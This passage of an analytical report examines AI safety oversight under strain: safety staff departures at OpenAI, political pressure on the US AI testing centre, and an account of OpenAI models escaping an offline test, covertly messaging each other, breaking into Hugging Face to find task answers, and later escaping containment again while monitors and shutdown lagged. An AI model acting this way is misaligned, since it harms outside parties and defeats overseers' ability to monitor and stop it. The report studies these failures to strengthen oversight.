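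- The AI group at SpaceX, xAI's owner, laid off about 60 people who worked on video and image generation, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. These were not safety staff, so turnover there isn't confined to safety either.

None of these cases gives a departure rate. OpenAI's AGI safety researchers may have left unusually fast in 2024, but these figures don't show that safety staff generally leave faster than their colleagues. A fair test would compare safety staff with other researchers of similar seniority at the same company over the same months.

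A departure can also move expertise from one company to another. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, and Scandinaro later moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Both stayed in the industry, but neither could keep testing the models of the company they had left.

Public accounts of why people leave are incomplete, too. From at least 2019 until the practice came to light in May 2024, OpenAI let departing employees keep the shares they had earned only if they signed a lifetime agreement not to criticise the company. Some earlier safety staff may have left quietly for the same reasons that later ones gave in public.

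### How departures do damage

Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A successor can copy the format of the last report but probably won't know which test once gave a misleading result, or which reassuring sentence colleagues argued about and removed. After Robinson left, OpenAI still published a system card for its next major model, GPT-6.2, so at least the visible part of the work continued.

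The risk of losing unwritten knowledge depends heavily on how many people share it. Suppose that each member of a team has a 47% chance of leaving within eight months, as in Kokotajlo's figures, and that people decide independently. If only one person knows how to run a test properly, the chance of losing that knowledge is also 47%. With two people it falls to 22%, and with three to 10%. A team with 20 specialised tests, each known to two people, would lose the ability to run about four of them properly, on average.

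This calculation is optimistic because people often don't decide independently whether to leave. Superalignment's two leaders left in the same month. Colleagues who share a specialism also tend to share a manager and the same frustrations. Written procedures and experts in different teams would therefore help more than a second expert in the same team.

A departure can also remove someone with enough standing to object. A junior evaluator may be able to run the same test as a department head but is less likely to get a launch delayed over the result. One former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but the loss it describes would not show up in a headcount, since Mądry's reassignment didn't reduce the number of employees.

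People who stay also learn from how the company treats those who object. In his farewell message, Brundage told colleagues that they overestimated the consequences of raising concerns. Two years later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

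OpenAI said the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation that found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has good reason to protect sensitive information, since attackers could exploit details of its safeguards. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage others from speaking up, because colleagues who aren't sure what the policies allow may say less than they are permitted to. Outside investigators would learn less if employees became nervous about answering their questions.

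Repeated reorganisations also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. Another former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised", and couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept those promises or who was working on them. Of the five technical and safety leaders on the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI created in May 2024, only two still had the same or similar jobs the following April. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July 2026. The group's chair serves a one-year term, which should keep the group from depending on one person, but some experience is lost with each change of chair.

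The remaining staff take on the extra work. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* repeats the Financial Times's account of frustration and burnout among OpenAI employees after many changes. Hiring replacements eventually helps, but the people who know the work best have to train them while testing the next model.

### Separate or embedded?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended merging safety into research by telling employees that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. A separate team that first sees a model shortly before release may not have time to fix the problems it finds. Gizmodo reports that Chen also said faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate than ever.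 The Next Web adds that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on.

The argument against having a safety team report to a research leader is that the team has less leverage, because the person who must approve a delay is also responsible for the work it would delay. Glaese now has both responsibilities. A fully separate team would still report to a chief executive with the same conflict, but more people would hear about a disagreement before someone settled it.

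Robinson's essay in The Atlantic urged AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster. This argument for redundancy doesn't settle whom evaluators should report to.

Accident investigations in aerospace are more relevant here. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the investigation board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification on behalf of the US regulator, and congressional investigators concluded in 2020 that this created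 conflicts of interest.

Both cases seem to favour separation, but Columbia also supports part of the opposing argument. Engineers close to the work worried about the damage while the shuttle was still in orbit and asked for pictures of it, but managers didn't pursue the request. The engineers had the expertise but couldn't make anyone act on it. If they had been moved to a distant safety office, they might have lost that expertise without gaining any more authority.

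This evidence has the same weakness as health-system studies that start after a disaster. Investigators examine organisations that failed but seldom compare them with similarly organised ones that did not, so the cases can show how a lack of independence contributed to an accident, but not how often independence prevents one.

An evaluator's place in the organisation chart may not determine their independence. An evaluator could get early access by working beside the engineers building a model's cyber capabilities, and still be independent if someone with no stake in the launch decided their pay and promotion and they had the right to take objections to the board. OpenAI still has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee, which may provide some of these protections. In November 2026 it also published rules for its outside assessors on settling disputes, talking to employees and disclosing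 conflicts of interest. Those assessors don't rely on OpenAI for promotion.

### What the August slowdown can and can't show

In early August 2026, days after the reported break-up of Preparedness, OpenAI slowed its next model because of the "Critical" cybersecurity finding. The Next Web points out that the timing doesn't establish a connection between the two events, and that OpenAI hasn't said who decided on the slowdown. The slowdown therefore doesn't prove that the reorganisation did no harm or that integration works.

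The slowdown shows that OpenAI could still run a dangerous-capability evaluation, recognise an alarming result and act on it. But the change was only days old. Most of the staff who had designed the evaluations were still at the company, and the tests predated the change, so the slowdown is at least as much evidence about the old arrangement as about the new one. The effects of lost expertise would appear later, when a new kind of model needs a test that nobody has written yet. The number of people on HIV treatment was similarly slow to reflect the 2025 aid cuts.

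OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to stop. Its framework required it to halt further development at the "Critical" level until it had specified suitable safeguards, and Nolan quotes several safety experts who had argued in July that its models had already reached that level. After the Hugging Face attack, even a badly weakened safety organisation might have noticed this particular danger.

Catching an obvious danger after a reorganisation is only weak evidence that oversight is still intact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks oversight is equally likely to be intact or weakened. If intact oversight would catch an obvious danger 95% of the time and weakened oversight 80% of the time, a catch raises the chance that oversight is intact only from 50% to 54%. For a subtle danger, which intact oversight might catch 60% of the time and weakened oversight 20%, a catch would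 raise it to 75%. Outsiders also hear about the models a company stops, but usually not about the ones it should have stopped.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The decision is somewhat better evidence than the August slowdown, since it involved another model and came two months after the change. Robinson resigned the same week, arguing that OpenAI's habit of finding problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". That criticism is compatible with the shelved launch, because tests can stop a bad launch at the last step while the company still takes too many risks during training and internal use, as it had before the Hugging Face attack.

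## How do government AI testing bodies fare in political and geopolitical crises?

A government testing body answers to politicians, who can change its orders overnight without dismissing any evaluators. The US centre is the best-documented example. It has had three names since 2023, and two directors and an acting director since April 2026. Its staff seem to have kept testing models throughout, but the centre has lost some of its freedom to publish and much of its independence from the White House.

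### The US centre up to the 2025 shutdown

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a budget of $10 million, according to Longterm Wiki. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Its first leaders included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

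From early on, the institute relied on other organisations. It chaired a taskforce called TRAINS. According to NIST, the taskforce's first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute also founded an international network of government testing bodies.

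Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, left in February, and NIST laid off 73 people, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. That figure covers all of NIST and doesn't show how many evaluators the institute lost. On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre's published tasks now include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation.

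Parts of the old organisation continued under the new name and mandate. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, and the taskforce was still giving feedback on evaluations in May 2026. The international network also continued, without "safety" in its name. It has since published *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, which covers good practice in automated testing. On 30 September 2025, the centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

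The federal government shut down the next day and did not reopen until 12 November. In a shutdown, agencies that depend on yearly funding from Congress must send most staff home, except those whose work protects life or property. A planned evaluation of an AI model doesn't obviously qualify. The centre did not publish on a fixed schedule, so its publication dates can't show how much testing it missed in those 43 days.

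A government shutdown can take most of an agency's staff off the job. In the 2025 shutdown, the Department of Homeland Security planned to keep 889 of the 2,540 employees of CISA, the US cyber agency, at work, or 35%. When the department's own funding lapsed in February 2026, it planned to keep 888 of 2,341, or 38%. The percentage rose only because CISA had shrunk by about 200 people between the two plans.

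These figures are planned headcounts and don't measure missed work. But the legal exception favours people who respond to attacks over people who look for weaknesses in advance, much as hospitals protected urgent operations during COVID-19. If the AI centre followed the same rule, a shutdown would stop most of its evaluations while companies kept releasing models, though someone would still be there to take a call about an incident.

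### Three heads in three months

In April 2026 the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, who lasted four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. In *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), the Daily Signal gives a milder version, in which the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. In a statement that the Daily Signal quoted in April, the department praised the scientific leadership of his replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

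Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios's *Scoop* reported a Commerce official's statement that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the White House had ousted both men. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head. On 20 July, Commerce said it expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the permanent post was still vacant on 8 November, 111 days later.

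By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term for AI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's account that three of the centre's senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, ABC News cited two former officials as saying that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

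A letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) puts the centre's share of the latest NIST budget at $10 million, the same as in 2023. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year loan. The think tank IFP estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it.

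The administration did not, however, try to deprive the centre of money. Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and NIST's budget request for 2027 would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million. The shortage of money is therefore better described as chronic stress than as a result of the political crisis.

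### Which functions continued?

The upheaval affected the centre's functions very differently.

| Function | After June 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Continued | Whether the centre tests as many models as before |
| Access to models | Continued, by voluntary agreement | Whether companies provide everything the testers need |
| Publication | Continued in part, mostly on Chinese models | What the centre has found but not published |
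| Independence | Weakened | Whether anyone has altered or suppressed a finding |

The clearest evidence that testing continued is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the centre and the British institute published three days after news of Fall's resignation. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier, on 16 July. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build tools for cyberattacks.

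The exercise covered only cyber capabilities, and Kimi K3's overall score was based on a single set of 41 tasks. Still, the centre's staff tested a new model with a foreign partner in a week while their director was leaving, which shows that they have kept much of their capacity. Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer that its testing was continuing as it always had.

The number of completed evaluations is a rough guide to whether the centre was testing as much as before. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 by May 2026. That is between 1.3 and 2.2 a month, depending on whether you count from the founding of the institute or from its first published tests a year later. At that pace, the total would have reached roughly 50 to 55 by early December. A new count well below 50 would suggest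 a decline, but a small shortfall would mean little because evaluations vary so much in size.

Several accounts have misread the figure of 40. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, describes a "public track record" of more than forty evaluations. NIST said the centre had *completed* them, and some were of models that companies had not released. Only a few led to public reports. The well-known reports on American models date from late 2024. A Republican senator later defended the centre by citing two reports from 2025 and 2026, both about DeepSeek. The public may therefore have been learning less about American models well before anyone told the centre to stop publishing.

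Access to models depends on goodwill. In May, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the centre test models before release, often with their safeguards reduced or removed. Earlier partnerships continued on renegotiated terms. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three agreements from its website without explanation, but this doesn't show that the agreements ended. The Kimi K3 report compared the Chinese model with American ones whose safeguards had been disabled, which suggests that the centre or its British partner had access that ordinary customers don't.

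Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, companies may give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Access is voluntary under the order, as it was in the draft, so a company under pressure to launch can offer less time or none.

Accounts conflict most on whether the centre still publishes its work. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre has published some work since then, so ABC News was too broad when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared 44 days after the report of the pause, and NIST also lists an assessment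 of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after that report. NIST has since published a page on that model's successor, guidance on preparing for AI incidents, and a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

The lapse was therefore partial, with gaps in particular subjects that a count of publications would not show. After June, the only individual models on which the centre is known to have published assessments are Chinese. The text of the Kimi K3 report gives an average score for the leading American models without naming them. Khanna also cited reports that the centre no longer publishes findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration's 2025 AI plan had told it to publish them "as appropriate".

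Independence is the hardest function to measure. The centre has never had much legal independence, since it has always sat inside a department whose mission is economic growth. In 2026, more political officials became closely involved in its work. Its senior staff were due to report to two White House officials, one of whom, Cairncross, had been among those who told the centre to stop publishing. Staff working under an acting director and a White House supervisor would need some courage to circulate a result that the White House didn't want.

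There is no documented case of officials changing a result, and the arrangement might have benefits. Some of the people ABC News describes think being nearer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. That is plausible, because the centre's main weakness before October was that decision-makers could ignore it. Transformer found that the centre was only peripherally involved when the government blocked two Anthropic models in June, even though its staff appear to have tested the technology days earlier. The same change can increase a body's influence and reduce its independence, so an assessment of the centre should score the two separately.

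Overall, the testers kept working but lost the ability to tell anyone what they found. In most health systems, by contrast, looking for hidden problems was among the first activities to stop. The type of shock probably explains the difference. Health systems lost staff, money and patients to COVID-19 and the 2025 aid cuts, while the centre mainly lost authority in the events of 2026.

### The case for secrecy

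The administration's reason for the pause was security. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The June order therefore directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, and it let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

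This argument has some merit. A criminal could learn from a detailed public report which model is best at breaking into which kind of system, and developers who know the exact test can train their models to pass it. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers that a small civilian office does not.

The best reply came from Ted Budd (2026), a U.S. senator from the president's Republican Party, who supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had let American businesses avoid unsafe products. Secrecy also has a drawback he didn't mention, because outsiders who can't see any results can't tell whether a classified testing programme works well or barely exists.

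A testing body can publish its conclusions without publishing the method of attack, so the two positions are closer than they look. The Kimi K3 report gave scores and a general warning without describing any usable exploit. A similar summary for American models would answer most of Budd's concerns at little risk, unless the government is mainly worried about embarrassing American companies.

Secrecy has extended beyond test results to the rules for testing. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued over the lack of information about how the government tests frontier models. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing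 Framework*. Publishing the testing procedure without the test questions seems unlikely to help an attacker.

The classified process also makes it harder to claim that American government testing has declined. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. If the NSA now runs tests that the centre used to run, the centre's output could fall while the government's total stays the same, just as births moved from public to private clinics in Monrovia during Ebola. Outsiders would find this nearly impossible to check because the process is classified.

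### The dispute with Anthropic and the war with Iran

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over how the military could use its models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the US government normally applies to suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

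If the Washington Post was right about why Burns had to leave, the dispute affected the testing centre's leadership. It apparently did not stop the centre from testing Anthropic's models. In the summer, Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it would have been reckless to invent the tests.

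The dispute's effect on access elsewhere in government is less clear. The NSA was using Mythos Preview in April despite the dispute. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that some of the agency had lost access to the newer Mythos 5. Three weeks earlier, Trump had made the NSA one of the agencies responsible for testing such models. It is unclear whether the people building the classified tests were among those who lost access. If they were, a dispute about military use directly reduced the government's ability to evaluate a leading model.

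A second conflict with Anthropic was going on at the same time. In August, five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) set out the dates:

- On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.
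- On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.
- On 30 June the department lifted the controls entirely.

The department first cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). Export law kept a frontier model off the market for 18 days, which no safety framework had done. This shows that the US government has strong power to withdraw a model, but its own specialist evaluators had little influence over when to use it. Senators asked which agencies decide, by what standard, and how a company can appeal.

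They also asked how the government would avoid cutting off allies. Read literally, an order against foreign nationals would cover evaluators at the British institute, so a longer ban could have ended allied testing of American models. The episode doesn't seem to have damaged relations between the two testing bodies, since they published the Kimi K3 assessment 23 days after the controls ended.

There is less evidence that the war the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 affected AI testing. Transformer, Khanna and the five senators all discuss what went wrong with the government's handling of frontier models that year, but none mentions the war. In the five months after the war began, the centre announced three access agreements and tested a model jointly with Britain. The war may still have drawn NSA and CISA specialists away from evaluating models, and the public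 would be unlikely to hear about it. The Pentagon dispute and the export controls also overlapped with the war, so even a clear fall in testing that spring would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government narrowed the institute's remit to risks with serious security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and removed bias and freedom of speech. Ministers deliberately gave up some oversight, and researchers worried about discrimination by AI systems had reason to object. The institute has since done strong work within its narrower remit.

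According to Transformer, the published reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from the American centre. UK AISI also supplied tests for GPT-6 Astra's system card that September. It also publishes its own results. When it reported on the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it announced that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way once the model's weights were public. Announcing a test in advance is an easy safeguard, because outsiders will notice if it doesn't happen.

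Money is one likely reason for the difference. ABC News puts the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's $15 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

The British institute also has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The interim appointment shows that a temporary head need not cripple a testing body. The institute is close to political leaders, as its counterpart in Washington is, and Transformer counts this as a strength in the British case. The difference is that British ministers are not known to have told the institute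 to stop publishing.

The comparison is also limited because the UK institute has not faced a government that wanted it quiet, although it survived a change of government in July 2024 and a change of name. Like its American counterpart, it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it could lose access quickly if relations with the companies worsened.

The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has strong powers but little public record of testing. It is part of the European Commission and had about 125 staff in 2025, whose work also includes research policy and support for European AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

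Political pressure has affected other parts of the EU's AI Act. In November 2025, after complaints from industry and the American government, the Commission proposed postponing duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for the powers over general-purpose models. Because the dates were fixed in law, the Commission had to propose the delay openly and seek the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. In Washington, officials could pause the centre's reports by issuing an instruction, which the public learned about from a newspaper.

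## Can a serious incident make a company's oversight stronger?

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Over the next four months OpenAI paused some of its training twice and rewrote its rules for isolating, monitoring and stopping models. The documents cover the incident, the response and the first test of the new rules, but OpenAI wrote most of these documents.

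### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws, in a test environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents working on separate tasks found unauthorized ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They then searched for the answers to the tasks and attacked Hugging Face to get them. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, played a smaller part.

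The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the models did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained control of a shared internal service | On-call staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop |
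| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline, closed the gaps they knew about and restarted cyber evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced an intrusion; OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
| 19–21 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | Staff followed up a new alert, stopped the evaluations, found the link and disclosed it |

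The alert that led OpenAI to the first break-in at Hugging Face came eight days after the break-in and almost eight weeks after an OpenAI team had seen models getting online. Poor detection doesn't fully explain the delay, because OpenAI's staff had detected something wrong three times before the break-in, but the information didn't reach people who understood what it meant. The responders on 27 June knew that the agents were leaving each other messages, but OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not grasp this.

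### What oversight had not covered

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI's accounts of what the monitors covered are hard to reconcile. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it had concentrated monitoring on internal use and frontier reinforcement learning runs. Eight days later, its technical report described a focus on internal coding "rather than research workloads". In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in the monitoring OpenAI was using in July, including a lack of coverage of reinforcement learning.

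This was not quite a lapse from an earlier standard, because OpenAI had apparently never monitored evaluations of this kind. The decision to let the run continue on 27 June was closer to a lapse. OpenAI had an incident response plan by then, but its published account doesn't establish whether the decision broke it.

OpenAI had also switched off many of the protections in the versions its customers use, partly on purpose, because a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of how well a model can hack. After the incident, the company found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A tester could probably leave out the filters but keep the instructions to stay within bounds, though cautious instructions might also lower the model's score.

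The test itself made matters worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI concluded that its models rarely gave up and that they took greater risks the longer they worked. The danger therefore came from a dangerous-capability evaluation, which is itself a form of oversight, and more testing of the same kind would have increased it.

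OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the monitors better at spotting this behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitors would probably do less well on a new kind of misbehaviour. An alert also achieves little if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as happened in June.

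### The August response

OpenAI's statement of 18 August describes the response in roughly this order:

1. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI halted research work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet.
2. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then examined each workload (a separate computing job) to decide whether it could resume.
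3. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure environments. Many other workloads were still waiting on 18 August.
4. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Meanwhile, staff attacked the research environment to look for weaknesses and extended the monitoring.
5. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and used smaller runs to check how the models behaved.

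The third step protected oversight from disruption by the incident response. Safety researchers use the same computers as everyone else, so a general halt presumably stopped some of their work too. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, which removed one of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Cyber testing as a whole did not stop for long, since by 7 August the company had enough results to decide that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI made the search for hidden problems an early priority, whereas many health systems under strain postponed theirs.

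The statement also set deadlines. The monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers any use with tools.

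The second deadline may be the most important change, because it changes what staff do when they are unsure. In June the run continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run with a serious alert stops unless someone can show it is safe to continue. It is unclear whether the June alert would have counted as serious. A company that wants fewer interruptions could also keep the rule but classify fewer alerts as serious.

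OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. eWeek reported the figure as a fifth of a whole computing cluster, which overstates it. If the monitored models used 40% of a cluster, monitoring them would use another 8%.

### Was the incident the cause?

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down that August: the Hugging Face incident and Astra. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, and its safety framework called for a halt at that level.

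Some of the reforms were also already under way. OpenAI had been building better monitoring for its long-running model, and described the monitoring publicly in the week it disclosed the incident. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases of misbehaviour, the new system caught considerably more of them, and the ones it missed were minor. According to the technical report, many of the alignment methods were also in development well before July.

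Still, the halt to tool-using work came right after the incident and more than two weeks before the August finding about Astra, so the incident almost certainly led to the first emergency measures. It probably also sped up and widened the later ones, but nobody can say by how much, especially as OpenAI was reorganising its Preparedness work at the same time.

### The second pause

The new rules were tested within five weeks. On 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) summarises the company's report. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone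 stopped it by hand.

The alert came well within OpenAI's 30-minute target, but the stop came roughly two hours late if the rule for serious alerts applied. Even so, the episode ended less than three hours after the alert, while in July the agents had been online for 11 days before OpenAI's staff began stopping the evaluations. Two incidents aren't enough to measure a trend, and the September one was much less serious, but the difference is large enough to suggest that monitoring had improved and that the weak point had moved from recognising a problem to ending it.

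OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), dates the suspension from 20 September to 1 October, when the company finished its investigation and security upgrades. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and instead planned a new run with more alignment work. This second pause was broader than the first because it included evaluations. Including them was sensible, given where the July incident began, but OpenAI went 11 days without some of the tests that oversight depends on.

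OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra during this pause. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had blamed persistence for much of what went wrong in July. Holding back a model partly for that reason is better evidence that the company learned from July than a promise would be, although OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny that week.

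### The November rules

In November, OpenAI set out longer-term rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. It also now uses safety cases, which it had called an aspiration in September. Its September guidelines for these cases cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

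Both escapes started in environments that were already supposed to be offline, so taking frontier training offline is a less drastic change than it sounds. The rule helps by extending the restriction to all frontier training, which leaves fewer exceptions to guard. Its success depends on how well OpenAI enforces the boundary. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a job now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

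A new central system carries out these stops. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, keeps working when other systems fail, and stops the models if it breaks down itself. These features address the September failure. The system also connects every research workload that runs a model, which matters because a company can't reliably stop a model without knowing where it is running. This addresses a less obvious problem from July. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that all work with the family of models behind the attack had ended, but six days later they found another version still running.

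The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. In September, there would still have been 18 minutes before someone acknowledged the alert, plus any time that person spent deciding what to do.

### Absorbing, adapting or transforming?

Blanchet and colleagues designed their three responses for health services, so applying them to OpenAI involves some judgement. The table classifies each step by its effect on oversight, not on the company's research.

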